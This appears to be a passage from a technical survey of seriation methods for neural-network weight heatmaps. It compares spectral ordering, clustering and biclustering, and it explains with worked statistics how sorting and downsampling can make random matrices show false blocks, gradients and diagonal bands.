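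Blanco and colleagues generated 450 test matrices with between 10 and 100 rows and gave a commercial solver one hour for each problem. For matrices with at least 30 rows, their path-based model always found a proven optimum for the measure of effectiveness and for stress with four neighbours, but did so in fewer than 10 per cent of cases for stress with eight neighbours. A more general model, which assigns each row and column to a position, failed on every matrix with 20 rows.

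The exact solutions were often only slightly better than those of standard heuristics. For stress with four neighbours, most heuristic results were within 5 per cent of the optimum. The gap was larger on some real tables. On one called Townships, a heuristic designed for the measure of effectiveness fell 10 per cent short of the best value.

These sizes cover small hidden layers but not a typical one of 512 units. An exact solution proves that no other order scores better on the chosen criterion, but it doesn't show whether the layer contains groups. Most weight matrices also have many negative values, and Hahsler, Buchta and Hornik (2024) note in *Infrastructure for Ordering Objects Using Seriation*, the manual of a widely used software package, that the measure of effectiveness is undefined for such matrices.

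### Spectral ordering

Spectral ordering avoids the search through permutations by solving an easier problem. Let A be a matrix of non-negative similarities, where Aᵢⱼ says how alike units i and j are. A natural criterion gives each unit a position πᵢ from 1 to n and minimises the sum of

Aᵢⱼ(πᵢ − πⱼ)²

over all pairs, so that very similar units pay a high price for being far apart. This is the 2-SUM problem. It is hard because the positions have to be whole numbers, each used once.

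The spectral method drops this requirement and lets each unit have any real coordinate xᵢ. It minimises

½ Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ(xᵢ − xⱼ)²

subject to Σxᵢ = 0 and Σxᵢ² = 1. The factor of ½ is there because the double sum counts every pair twice. Without the two constraints, placing all units at the same point would give a perfect score of zero.

Expanding the square turns the problem into standard linear algebra. Let D be the diagonal matrix that holds the row sums of A, and let L = D − A, a matrix known as the graph Laplacian. Then

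½ Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ(xᵢ² + xⱼ² − 2xᵢxⱼ) = xᵀDx − xᵀAx = xᵀLx.

The smallest eigenvalue of L is 0, and its eigenvector gives all units the same coordinate, which the first constraint rules out. The minimum is therefore the next eigenvalue, called the Fiedler value, and the coordinates that achieve it form the Fiedler vector. Sorting the units by these coordinates gives the order. Computers can do this for large matrices. For example, Concas and colleagues ran their program on banded test matrices with 32,768 rows.

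In the six-unit layer, A is the weight matrix itself. The 9s on the diagonal cancel in L, so the row of L for unit 4 has 7 + 4 = 11 on the diagonal, −7 for unit 1, −4 for unit 6 and zeros elsewhere. The Fiedler value is about 0.61, and the coordinates are:

| Unit | 4 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate | −0.427 | −0.418 | −0.378 | 0.374 | 0.417 | 0.432 |

As a check, the row for unit 4 gives 11·(−0.427) − 7·(−0.418) − 4·(−0.378) ≈ −0.26, which matches 0.61·(−0.427) up to rounding. The heatmap in this order is:

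| Unit | 4 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **4** | 9 | 7 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **1** | 7 | 9 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **6** | 4 | 8 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **2** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 8 | 3 |
| **5** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 9 | 6 |
| **3** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 |

This heatmap has the same two blocks as the clustering order, but the weight of 1 has moved from the far corners to the centre, where it connects the blocks and could make the order look like a gradual progression from unit 4 to unit 3. The coordinates jump by 0.75 between units 6 and 2, while neighbours within a group differ by less than 0.05. The heatmap doesn't show this jump because it gives every row the same height.

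Seriating a weight matrix W between two different layers requires a similarity matrix for each axis, such as WWᵀ for the rows and WᵀW for the columns. Two rows with opposite weights then have a negative similarity. To remove negative values, Concas and colleagues subtract the smallest entry of the similarity matrix from every entry, which leaves the Fiedler vectors unchanged.

### When spectral ordering is provably right

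A symmetric matrix has Robinson form if its entries never increase as one moves away from the diagonal along a row or column. The last heatmap has this form. For example, the row for unit 6 falls from 9 to 8 and 4 on one side and to 1, 0 and 0 on the other. If some order puts a connected similarity matrix into Robinson form, spectral ordering, which sorts by the Fiedler vector, is guaranteed to find such an order. Atkins and colleagues proved this theorem in 1998, and *Reconstructing Latent Orderings by Spectral Clustering* (Recanati, Kerdreux and d'Aspremont, 2018) restates it.

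If several units have the same coordinate, the algorithm runs again on those units alone. If the matrix falls into unconnected parts, the algorithm orders each part separately, and nothing determines the order of the parts. For example, if the weight between units 2 and 6 were 0 instead of 1, the two groups would be unconnected. Either group could then come first and each could run in either direction, which gives eight equally good orders.

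Concas and colleagues applied the spectral algorithm to a table of eleven graves from Bornholm and twelve types of brooch. They shuffled the order of the graves, and the algorithm returned a single order and its reverse. The filled cells lay slightly closer to the diagonal than in the order archaeologists had worked out by hand.

When similarities between units form a ring, no linear order can place every similar pair side by side. Concas and colleagues give an example with five units in a ring, each similar only to its two neighbours. Two independent eigenvectors then share the Fiedler value, and so does every mixture of them. Sorting the units by 10,000 random mixtures produced ten different orders, or five if an order and its reverse count as one, and none of them followed the ring around. Recanati and colleagues handle such data by using two eigenvectors as coordinates in a plane, which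 places the units on a circle.

Concas and colleagues also treat a matrix as orderable if each Fiedler value the algorithm computes belongs to only one vector. This test is too lenient. Slightly weakening one link of the ring gives the two vectors different eigenvalues, so the ring passes even though no order puts it into Robinson form. Almost any matrix of random similarities passes for the same reason. A safer test is to apply the order and check whether the entries decrease away from the diagonal.

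Trained weights will almost never pass that stricter test exactly, because the theorem assumes similarities without noise. The algorithm still returns an order, which may be a sensible compromise, but the theorem's guarantee no longer applies.

### Counting departures from the ideal

Anti-Robinson criteria measure how far a heatmap is from the ideal shape, in which dissimilarities grow with distance from the diagonal. For any three units i, k and j in that order, the outer pair (i, j) should be at least as dissimilar as either inner pair, (i, k) or (k, j). Each inner pair that is more dissimilar than the outer pair counts as an anti-Robinson event.

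Hahsler and colleagues list several ways of turning these comparisons into a score. A program can count the events, weight each one by its size, or subtract the failures from the successes. It can also restrict the count to a window around the diagonal. The narrower the window, the more the score depends on local order rather than the overall arrangement.

Six units give 20 triples and 40 comparisons. The table compares the three example orders on this count and two earlier criteria. Lower values are better for every criterion. The path length uses 9 minus the weight as the distance, and the 2-SUM counts each pair once.

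| Order | Path length | Anti-Robinson events | 2-SUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean sort: 1, 5, 6, 2, 4, 3 | 44 | 18 | 301 |
| Clustering: 6, 1, 4, 3, 5, 2 | 16 | 4 | 82 |
| Spectral: 4, 1, 6, 2, 5, 3 | 15 | 0 | 58 |

The criteria give the same ranking, but the sizes of the differences vary. The clustering and spectral orders have nearly the same path length, because path length depends only on adjacent units. Their 2-SUM scores differ clearly, because the clustering order places the two connected units five positions apart, and multiplying their weight of 1 by the squared distance adds 25 to the score.

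### Biclustering

The methods so far order rows by their similarity to other rows. Biclustering groups rows and columns together to find a set of receiving units and a set of sending units whose submatrix stands out. It suits the weight matrix between two different hidden layers well, because a group of receiving units may share strong weights from only a few sending units.

Spectral co-clustering is a common version. It treats the matrix as a network with rows on one side and columns on the other, where each cell gives the strength of one link. The method has four steps:

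1. Divide each cell by the square root of its row sum times its column sum, so that rows and columns with large totals do not dominate.
2. Compute the singular vectors of the scaled matrix, which come in pairs, one for the rows and one for the columns. Discard the first pair, which reflects only the totals.
3. Use the next few pairs, rescaled by the same totals, as coordinates that place rows and columns in a common space, and divide all the points into k groups.
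4. Draw the heatmap with the rows and columns of each group together.

The sums under the square root require non-negative entries. An analyst can use absolute weights instead, but this discards their signs. The analyst also chooses k, the number of groups, in advance. If k is five, the method returns five groups even when the matrix is pure noise, and it doesn't determine the order within each group.

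### Which patterns each method favours

Each method favours a particular pattern. Sorting by a row statistic produces a gradient from one edge of the heatmap to the other. Clustering keeps each branch of its tree together, which favours blocks on the diagonal of a similarity matrix, while biclustering favours rectangular blocks in a weight matrix. Shortest-path methods produce smooth changes between neighbours but do not directly constrain units further apart. Spectral and anti-Robinson methods favour a broad diagonal band that fades towards the corners.

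In *ReorderBench*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested how well such methods recover known patterns. They generated about 8.5 million symmetric matrices with 100 to 400 rows. Each contained one of four patterns: blocks on the diagonal, blocks off the diagonal, stars (a row and a column that cross) or bands (thin lines parallel to the diagonal, unlike the broad band described above). They then added noise and shuffled many of the matrices to varying degrees.

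To score a result, their program looks for the planted pattern and finds the regions that match it best. Each region receives

S = Sₑ(1 − S_d)(1 − Sᵥ),

where Sₑ is the share of filled cells, S_d measures how far gaps break the region into pieces, and Sᵥ measures departures from Robinson form. A region that is 90 per cent filled, in one piece and perfectly graded would score 0.9. An algorithm's performance is its score relative to that of the same matrix before shuffling. In a separate study with three experts, these scores agreed with human judgements better than four older criteria did.

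Zhu and colleagues evaluated 45 existing algorithms. The table gives average performance on matrices with continuous values, which resemble weight matrices more than binary matrices do.

| Method | Diagonal blocks | Off-diagonal blocks | Stars | Bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering with optimal leaf ordering (Ward) | 0.836 | 0.751 | 0.367 | 0.194 |
| Travelling-salesman solver (BEA_TSP) | 0.780 | 0.722 | 0.329 | 0.190 |
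| SPIN, which repeatedly moves rows to better neighbourhoods | 0.727 | 0.613 | 0.427 | 0.167 |
| First principal component | 0.539 | 0.525 | 0.368 | 0.171 |
| Spectral ordering (normalised) | 0.517 | 0.443 | 0.237 | 0.161 |
| Barycenter, which uses the average position of a row's entries | 0.360 | 0.414 | 0.264 | 0.252 |
| Neural network trained on the benchmark | 0.926 | 0.912 | 0.854 | 0.759 |

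Existing methods recovered blocks fairly well but stars and bands poorly. Zhu and colleagues suggest this is because most criteria place similar rows together, and a little noise greatly changes the similarity between two rows that contain only a thin line. Finding no thin bands after sorting a weight matrix with these methods is therefore weak evidence that none exist.

An older experiment by Wilkinson ranked the methods differently. He generated matrices with five kinds of structure, shuffled them and measured how well several methods restored the original order. Wilkinson and Friendly report that sorting by singular vectors did best overall, and they recommend clustering only for data that suit a cluster model. Sorting by the first principal component is closely related to that method, but it did much worse than clustering on the blocks of *ReorderBench*. The two results are compatible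 because restoring a complete order and making planted blocks visible are different tasks. Clustering can display a block perfectly while placing its rows in the wrong order.

Neither experiment used matrices that closely resemble a weight heatmap. Zhu and colleagues used symmetric matrices with values between 0 and 1, and left out biclustering because it does not suit symmetric matrices. The neural network scored highly on matrices generated in the same way as its training data. It combines several models, each trained to restore one kind of pattern, and a scoring model selects the best-looking output. Every matrix in the training set contained a planted pattern, so the benchmark does not test what the network would produce from a matrix without one.

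## How can clustering produce blocks from pure noise?

Clustering software will order the rows and columns of any matrix, even one of random numbers, and the sorted heatmap often shows blocks. Sorting brings together many of the scattered cells that are high by chance. This is possible because the software uses the values themselves to set the order, and there are a vast number of possible orders. For simple kinds of sorting, a short calculation gives the strength of the resulting pattern.

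### Sorting only the rows

Take a matrix W with n rows and n columns of independent standard normal values, which have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The weights of an untrained layer often look like this, apart from their scale. Give each row i a sign aᵢ, either +1 or −1, and each column j a sign bⱼ. Grouping the rows and columns by sign divides the heatmap into four blocks. The row and column signs agree in two diagonally opposite blocks and disagree in the other two. The contrast

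C = (1/n²) Σᵢⱼ aᵢWᵢⱼbⱼ

measures how strongly the matrix resembles a two-by-two checkerboard. A contrast of 0.1 means, roughly, that cells average 0.1 where the signs agree and −0.1 where they disagree.

If someone chooses all the signs before seeing the values, C is an average of n² independent normal numbers. Its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1/n, or 0.01 for n = 100.

Now suppose that the columns keep their stored order, with +1 for the left half and −1 for the right half, and that an analyst sorts only the rows. For each row, the analyst computes Rᵢ = Σⱼ bⱼWᵢⱼ, the total of the left half minus the total of the right half. Rows with a positive Rᵢ go to the top and the others to the bottom. Each row now contributes |Rᵢ| to the contrast instead of Rᵢ, so positive and negative rows no longer cancel. Rᵢ has standard deviation √n, and the average magnitude of a normal variable is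 √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 times its standard deviation. The contrast is therefore

C ≈ (1/n²) · n · √(2n/π) = √(2/π)/√n,

which is 0.080 for n = 100. A naive z-score divides this by 0.01, the standard deviation for a split chosen in advance, and comes to 8. Scientists usually consider a z-score of 5 overwhelming evidence, yet this one comes from random numbers and a single yes-or-no decision per row.

### The checkerboard

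Sorting the columns as well makes the pattern stronger. Spectral methods do this with the top singular vectors of W, the unit vectors u and v that maximize uᵀWv. The maximum, s, is the top singular value. The simplest such method labels row i with the sign of uᵢ and column j with the sign of vⱼ. For large n, the contrast follows in five steps.

1. The top singular value is about 2√n. This is the square case of a theorem by Geman, which Sun and Nobel (2010), in *On the maximal size of Large-Average and ANOVA-fit Submatrices*, restate for rectangular matrices.
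2. Gaussian noise has no preferred direction, so u and v point in random directions. Their coordinates behave like normal numbers with standard deviation 1/√n, and have an average magnitude of √(2/π)/√n.
3. The sign vector a therefore overlaps with u by aᵀu = Σ|uᵢ| ≈ n · √(2/π)/√n = √(2n/π). The overlap of b with v is the same.
4. Write a as √(2n/π)u plus a remainder a′ perpendicular to u, and b as √(2n/π)v plus a remainder b′ perpendicular to v. The cross terms vanish because Wv = su and uᵀW = svᵀ, which leaves aᵀWb ≈ s · (2n/π) + a′ᵀWb′. The last term averages about 0 and has a typical size of 0.36n. For n = 100 that is 36, against 1,273 for the main term.
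5. Dropping the small term and dividing by the number of cells gives

C ≈ 2√n · (2n/π) / n² = (4/π)/√n.

For n = 100, the contrast is about 0.127 standard deviations per cell, and the naive z-score is (4/π)√n ≈ 12.7. Both figures are large-n approximations. At this size, the top singular value is typically about 2 per cent below 2√n, so the contrast is closer to 0.125.

In a recurrent layer, rows and columns must share one order, which leaves less freedom to reorder them. The leading eigenvector of (W + Wᵀ)/2 gives approximately the best single split. The top eigenvalue of this symmetric matrix is about √(2n), so the same steps give a contrast of (2√2/π)/√n, or 0.090 for n = 100. The heatmap then has two warm blocks on the diagonal and two cool blocks off it, as if the layer had two groups of units that excite their own members.

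The expected contrast of a false checkerboard also cannot exceed 2√(2/π)/√n, or about 1.60/√n. *RDT based upper bounds on the largest average submatrix values* (Stojnic, 2026) limits the mean of a single block by comparing the matrix with an easier random problem, in which each row and column has one random score and the expected best result is at least as high as in the original. The same comparison gives the checkerboard bound, because the best signs in the easier problem match the signs of the scores.

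| How the split is chosen, for n = 100 | Average contrast | Naive z-score |
|---|---|---|
| Rows and columns both fixed in advance | 0 | 0 |
| Rows sorted, columns fixed | 0.080 | 8.0 |
| One split shared by rows and columns | 0.090 | 9.0 |
| Separate splits from the top singular vectors | 0.127 | 12.7 |
| Ceiling for the best separate splits | 0.160 | 16.0 |

The singular vectors therefore reach at least 80 per cent of the best possible contrast. An analyst can improve on them by holding the column signs fixed and choosing the best sign for each row, then holding the row signs fixed and choosing the best sign for each column. Neither step lowers the contrast.

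In pure noise, a checkerboard chosen in advance has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻³⁷ of reaching a z-score of 12.7. But 100 rows and 100 columns allow 2¹⁹⁹ different checkerboards, or about 8 × 10⁵⁹. Multiplying this count by the probability gives an average of more than 10²³ checkerboards at least this strong in each noise matrix, and the sorting only has to find one of them.

Larger matrices have fainter false checkerboards but higher naive z-scores. For m rows and n columns, the contrast is (2/π)(1/√m + 1/√n) and the z-score is (2/π)(√m + √n). A 4,096 by 1,024 noise matrix has a contrast of 0.03 but a z-score of 61. Someone who applies an ordinary significance test after sorting will therefore be most confident about the largest layers.

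### When real groups exist but the blocks are false

The same kind of split can fail even if the data do contain groups. Nadakuditi and Newman (2012), in *Graph spectra and the detectability of community structure in networks*, studied random networks with two hidden groups of equal size, and split them by the signs of a leading eigenvector. Let c_in be n times the probability of a link between two nodes in the same group, and c_out be n times the probability for nodes in different groups. In large networks, the eigenvector carries information about the groups only if

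c_in − c_out > √(2(c_in + c_out)).

For example, c_in = 12 and c_out = 6 lie exactly on the threshold. An average node then has six links within its own group and only three to the other group, yet the method cannot recover the groups. The eigenvector still has positive and negative entries, so the software returns two groups and draws two blocks, but these are unrelated to the real groups. Nadakuditi and Newman use their calculation and earlier work on statistical inference to argue that no other practical method would succeed below this threshold.

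Spectral methods can also miss small blocks. Sun and Nobel consider an n-by-n noise matrix with the mean of one k-by-k block raised by a fixed amount. If k grows faster than log n but slower than √n, the block is far too large to be a chance result, yet the top singular vectors become perpendicular to it as n grows. A checkerboard drawn from those vectors would consist of noise and cut across the real block.

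### The brightest block in a noise matrix

Biclustering software often looks for one block with a high mean instead of dividing the whole matrix. The strongest block it could find in noise follows from a counting argument. The mean of any particular k-by-k block is normal with standard deviation 1/k, because it averages k² cells. There are N = (n choose k)² such blocks, since the k rows and the k columns can each be any subset. The largest of N independent standard normal numbers is about √(2 log N), where log is the natural logarithm. For small k, log N is roughly 2k log n, so the best block has a mean of about

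(1/k)√(4k log n) = 2√(log n / k).

The blocks overlap, so their means are not independent. Bhamidi, Dey and Nobel (2012), in *Energy Landscape for Large Average Submatrix Detection Problems in Gaussian Random Matrices*, prove that the answer is the same as if they were. Their most precise result covers block sizes k up to a constant times log n / log log n. The leading formula holds for much larger blocks, as long as log k is small compared with log n.

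The formula gives values that are somewhat too high at realistic sizes. The table therefore also lists, for a 512 × 512 layer, the mean at which the expected number of such blocks falls to one. Blocks with a higher mean are unlikely to exist.

| Block size | Standard deviation of the mean, block fixed in advance | 2√(log n / k) | Mean at which one block is expected | Naive z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
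| 2 × 2 | 0.50 | 3.53 | 3.22 | 6.4 |
| 5 × 5 | 0.20 | 2.23 | 1.99 | 10.0 |
| 10 × 10 | 0.10 | 1.58 | 1.35 | 13.5 |
| 20 × 20 | 0.05 | 1.12 | 0.90 | 17.9 |

Bhamidi and colleagues prove that, in a large noise matrix, the side length of the largest square block above a given mean brightness is almost always one of two consecutive whole numbers. With 512 rows and columns and a mean of at least 1, the expected number of 16 by 16 blocks is about 450, but the expected number of 17 by 17 blocks is only about 0.02, so the largest is most likely 16 by 16. About 84 per cent of its cells would be positive, and it would be obvious in the corner of a sorted heatmap.

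Inspecting the cells inside a block does not help to tell a chance block from a real one. Bhamidi and colleagues show that, for a fixed block size in a large matrix of noise, the brightest block has the same distribution as any other block once each block's mean is subtracted. The brightest chance block therefore stands out because all its cells are shifted together, not because a few are extreme, and a real block would look the same.

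The formula 2√(log n / k) does not hold when the block takes up a fixed share of the matrix. Erba, Krzakala and colleagues (2023) analysed that case in *Statistical mechanics of the maximum-average submatrix problem*, using methods from the physics of disordered materials. When the share is small, their result amounts to replacing log n with log(n/k), which lowers the mean because large blocks offer fewer choices per row. For larger shares the optimum has no simple formula, but Stojnic gives explicit upper bounds. The best block made of half the rows and half the columns has an expected mean of at most about 2.26/√n. For n = 100 this bound is about 0.226, compared with 0.127 in each block of the checkerboard. The single block can be brighter because its rows and columns are chosen for that block alone, while the checkerboard's must fit all four blocks.

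These results assume normal values. Trained weights can include a few very large values, and the limits may then be different.

### What a quick search can find

No program can examine every block in a large matrix, so the best block may stay hidden. This offers little protection, because simple searches come close to it. The large-average-submatrix search, known as LAS, works as follows:

1. Pick k columns at random.
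2. Add up each row over those columns and keep the k rows with the largest sums.
3. Add up each column over those rows and keep the k columns with the largest sums.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the block stops changing.

The analyst runs the search from many random starts and reports the brightest result. Bhamidi and colleagues found that a typical stopping point has a mean of about √(2 log n / k), which is 71 per cent (1/√2) of the best possible value. They suspected that the search itself ends at this level, and Gamarnik and Li (2016) proved it for blocks of fixed size in *Finding a Large Submatrix of a Gaussian Random Matrix*. The search takes only a few rounds, however large the matrix is. There are on the order of nᵏ/(log n)^((k−1)/2) possible stopping points, so different starts usually lead to different blocks.

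Gamarnik and Li also introduced a better search. It starts from one row and chooses the column where that row has its largest value. It then adds the row with the largest value in that column, then the column with the largest sum over the two chosen rows, and keeps alternating until the block has k rows and k columns. For large k, the block's mean reaches (4/3)√(2 log n / k), or about 94 per cent of the optimum.

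Bhamidi, Gamarnik and Gong (2025), in *Finding a Dense Submatrix of a Random Matrix*, prove that 94 per cent is the limit for a class of methods they call online algorithms. Such an algorithm reads the matrix in k stages, and at each stage it must choose one more row and column without looking ahead or changing earlier choices. The probability that it beats the limit by any fixed margin shrinks exponentially in k log n. The researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm can beat the limit when k grows with n, but proving this would settle the open question of whether P equals NP.

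The last 6 per cent matters to computer scientists but makes little difference to someone reading a heatmap. At 71 per cent of the optimum, a 10-by-10 block in a 512-by-512 noise matrix would still have a mean of about 0.95 and a naive z-score above 9. For blocks that fill a large share of the matrix, even LAS may be nearly optimal. In Stojnic's experiments with matrices of about 1,000 rows, LAS came close to the theoretical predictions, and was within about 0.01 per cent of them in some size ranges.

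### Communities in random networks

Network scientists met the same problem when they began to divide networks into communities, groups of nodes with many links inside and few between them. A standard measure of such a division is its modularity,

M = Σₛ [lₛ/L − (dₛ/2L)²].

Here L is the number of links in the network, lₛ is the number inside community s, and dₛ is the number of link ends attached to its nodes. The subtracted term is the share of links expected inside the community if links were placed without regard to the division. Community-finding programs search for the division with the highest modularity.

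In *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks* (2004), Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral studied how high modularity can be in random graphs, which have no communities because every pair of nodes has the same probability of a link. A random graph with 200 nodes and a link probability of 0.02 has about 400 links. Dividing the nodes at random into seven equal groups would leave about 8 links inside each group. But the graph typically also has a division with about 36 links inside each group, which gives a modularity of about 0.49.

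If someone draws this network as a heatmap with each group's nodes together, seven squares appear on the diagonal. About 9 per cent of the cells in the squares are filled, ten times the density elsewhere, although every cell had the same chance of being filled.

Guimerà and colleagues' explanation is the same as the one for the false checkerboard. Any given division is very unlikely to have so many internal links, but there are so many divisions that one of them usually does. They confirmed their estimates with a numerical search, and also found high modularity in random networks with a few highly connected nodes. Because a random graph can have the same modularity as a network built with real communities, they argue that researchers should always compare a network's modularity with that of a random graph, and not treat a high value by itself as evidence of communities.

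The effect is strongest in sparse networks. In large random graphs, modularity falls roughly as the average number of links per node to the power −2/3, so a graph with an eighth as many links per node has about four times the modularity. This can mislead anyone who turns a recurrent weight matrix into a network by keeping only the strongest connections, because a stricter threshold makes the communities look clearer even if the weights are random.

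### Shrinking the heatmap

The false checkerboard is faint, and most readers would see only speckle if every cell had its own pixel. In a 100 by 100 matrix, about 55 per cent of the cells in a warm block are positive, compared with about 45 per cent in a cool block. In a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix, the contrast is only 0.040, and less than 52 per cent of the cells in a warm block are positive.

But heatmaps of large matrices rarely have one pixel per cell, because a screen or printed page often has too little room and the software has to shrink the picture. If it does this by averaging, each pixel shows the mean of a small square of neighbouring cells. Sun and Nobel note that the mean of a block of M independent standard normal values has variance 1/M. Averaging squares of 16 by 16 cells therefore divides the standard deviation of the noise by 16. It leaves the contrast unchanged, because sorting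 has placed cells with the same small shift next to each other.

If a matrix with n rows and columns is drawn with p pixels on each side, the ratio of contrast to noise in a pixel is

(4/π)√n / p.

The table applies this to the sorted 1,024 by 1,024 noise matrix. The last column gives the percentage of pixels whose sign matches that of their block, and 50 per cent would mean no visible pattern.

| Picture size in pixels | Cells per pixel | Noise per pixel | Contrast divided by noise | Pixels that match their block |
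|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 × 1,024 | 1 | 1 | 0.04 | 52% |
| 256 × 256 | 16 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 56% |
| 64 × 64 | 256 | 0.063 | 0.64 | 74% |
| 32 × 32 | 1,024 | 0.031 | 1.27 | 90% |
| 16 × 16 | 4,096 | 0.016 | 2.55 | 99% |

Thumbnails are the most misleading, for instance in a figure that shows every layer of a model side by side. A medium-sized picture can also mislead, because neighbouring pixels blend together at a distance.

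The colour scale can strengthen the effect. Values in the original matrix range from about -5 to 5, and a shift of 0.04 is invisible on a scale that covers that range. After the matrix is averaged down to 32 by 32 pixels, nearly all values lie within 0.15 of zero. If the software then stretches the colours to fit the averaged values, the blocks appear in strong red and blue. A colour bar that ends at 0.15 for weights with a standard deviation of 1 is a sign that this has happened.

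Shrinking the heatmap does not have this effect if the software keeps one cell per pixel and drops the rest, because the noise then stays at full strength. Averaging can also hide small blocks. A 5-by-5 block with a mean of 2 stands out at full size, but in the 32-by-32 picture it adds only about 0.05 to a single pixel.

Averaging the same matrix before sorting produces an even grey with slight speckle, since every square mixes high and low cells. If a figure shows the matrix before and after clustering, both shrunk to the same size, the first image is therefore nearly uniform grey and the second has clean blocks. A matrix of random numbers produces this contrast too, so the comparison can make clustering appear to uncover structure that isn't there.

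## How can sorting produce gradients and diagonal bands from noise?

Sorting the rows by a single number is enough to produce gradients and diagonal bands from noise, whereas false blocks come from choosing among a vast number of orders. The strength of the pattern follows from order statistics, which are the values of a random sample ranked from smallest to largest. Unless stated otherwise, the examples below use a 100 × 100 matrix of independent standard normal values.

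### Sorting rows by their mean

The mean of 100 standard normal values has a standard deviation of 1/√100 = 0.1, so the row means of a noise matrix differ slightly. After sorting from largest to smallest, the expected mean of the row in position i is about

(1/√n) · Φ⁻¹(1 − (i − 0.375)/(n + 0.25)),

where Φ⁻¹ turns a proportion into the matching value of a standard normal variable. The top row has an expected mean of 0.25, the 10th row 0.13 and the 25th row 0.07. The means pass through zero in the middle, and the lower half mirrors the upper half. About 60 per cent of the cells in the top row are positive, compared with 40 per cent in the bottom row.

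The gradient is so regular that row position and row mean have a correlation of about √(3/π) ≈ 0.98, however large the matrix is. An ordinary test for a trend across the 100 rows would give a z-score of about 9.8, because the test assumes that the order doesn't depend on the means.

Sorting the columns by their means as well makes the heatmap fade from one corner to the opposite one. The expected value of a cell is then roughly its row mean plus its column mean, which is 0.50 in the warmest corner and −0.50 in the coolest. A reader could mistake this for a layer in which the most active receivers respond to the most active senders.

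In a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix, the top row has an expected mean of only 0.10, but shrinking the heatmap makes the gradient easier to see, as it does with a false checkerboard. If the software averages the matrix down to 32 by 32 pixels, the pixels in the top strip have a mean of 0.07 and a noise level of 0.03, so about 99 per cent of them are positive.

Small changes to the weights can also reorder the rows behind such a gradient, because rows in the middle of the list have nearly equal means. In the 100-row example, adjacent rows in the middle differ by about 0.0025. De Sousa Trias, Mitrea and colleagues (2023) found a similar problem in *Find the Lady* when they ranked the units of a trained image network by the size of their weights. The smallest gap between two units was around 0.00001, and rounding the weights changed the ranking before it reduced the network's accuracy.

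Units in a trained layer may have means that really differ. The standard deviation of the row means is then larger than the standard deviation of the weights divided by √n, which you can check without sorting.

### Sorting values instead of units

Heatmap software normally moves whole rows or columns, so each weight keeps its sender and receiver. Sorting the values within each row separately can move a weight to a different sender's column. In the three-unit network used earlier, units A, B and C have the input weights (3, −2), (1, 2) and (2, −1). Sorting each row in ascending order gives (−2, 3), (1, 2) and (−1, 2). The left column now contains the weights from input 2 for A and C, but the weight from input 1 for B. The sorted matrix defines a different network, whose output for the input (1, 2) is 0 instead of 1.

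This kind of sorting turns noise into a strong gradient from left to right. The expected values run from −2.51 in the first column to 2.51 in the last, and the middle cells differ between rows by only about 0.13. All 100 rows look almost the same, as if every unit had learned the same weights.

Qiu and Suda (2020), in *Train-by-Reconnect*, sorted trained weights in this way. Their weight matrices have one column per receiving unit, so they sorted each column separately, and a row no longer held the weights from a single sending unit. Their main example is a layer of 4,096 units in VGG16, an image network. The weights of each unit looked like random points when plotted in stored order. After sorting, the 4,096 curves lay almost on top of one another. Qiu and Suda found similar patterns in most layers of VGG16 and in every other trained convolutional network they tested. They concluded that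 training stores most of its information in which connection carries which value.

They did not sort a random or untrained matrix for comparison. Each unit in that VGG16 layer has 25,088 incoming weights. If these were independent draws from one normal distribution, the units' sorted curves would differ by less than 0.01 standard deviations across their middle half, so the curves would coincide in a random matrix too. A layer's units usually draw their starting weights from the same distribution, so their curves should match even before training. The sorted plots show that the units' weights still have similar distributions after training, which is a much weaker result.

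Qiu and Suda have better evidence from a training method that only rearranges random weights. An ordinary optimiser adjusts the weights for a number of steps. The method then restores each unit's original random values but orders them to match the adjusted weights, so the largest original value goes where the largest adjusted weight was, and so on. On handwritten digits, the trained network had a test error of about 0.24 per cent, slightly better than ordinary training with the same optimiser. The arrangement of fixed values can therefore hold enough information for that task.

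In one experiment, Qiu and Suda made the replacement only once, after ordinary training had finished. Accuracy on a task with ten image classes was 13.8 per cent, close to the 10 per cent expected from guessing, so the ranking may not hold most of the information in a network trained the usual way. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of ranking, because the replacement changes the size of the weights as well as their exact values, but it is evidence against treating the matching curves as proof that location is what matters.

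### Sorting rows by the position of their peak

A diagonal band appears when software sorts rows by the column that contains each row's largest value. Rows that peak in the first columns go to the top, and those that peak in the last columns go to the bottom.

The probability that all n values in a row are below t is Φ(t)ⁿ, where Φ is the normal distribution function. With φ for the normal density, the expected largest value is therefore

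∫ t · nφ(t)Φ(t)ⁿ⁻¹ dt,

which is about 2.51 for 100 columns. The other 99 cells in the row have a mean of about −0.03. Sorting places these peaks along a line from the top left to the bottom right, so a bright ridge crosses a background of ordinary noise. The mean of 100 cells chosen in advance has a standard deviation of 0.1, which gives the ridge a naive z-score of 25.

The ridge is not perfectly straight. In noise, each row's peak is equally likely to fall in any column. On average, 37 of the 100 columns contain no peak, so the ridge jumps sideways over these and runs straight down where several rows peak in the same column. Halfway down the picture, it typically strays about five columns from the diagonal. Dividing each row by its maximum, a common way to make rows comparable, gives every cell on the ridge the same brightest colour and makes the line look more solid.

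The ridge brightens slowly as the matrix gets wider. With 1,000 columns, the expected maximum is 3.24. Shrinking the picture by averaging weakens the ridge, because each peak is a single bright cell that gets averaged with ordinary ones.

In a matrix between two hidden layers, the column order is arbitrary too. Shuffling the columns and sorting the rows by peak again would produce another diagonal. Such a diagonal therefore cannot show that information passes through the layer in sequence, even if the large weights are real.

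The problem is familiar in neuroscience, where the columns often stand for time or place. Researchers sort recorded brain cells by when their activity peaks and look for a diagonal, which would suggest that the cells fire one after another. *Neuronal activation sequences in lateral prefrontal cortex encode visuospatial working memory* acknowledges that sorting may produce sequences from random data. It reports bands of increased firing in the real recordings but not in shuffled ones.

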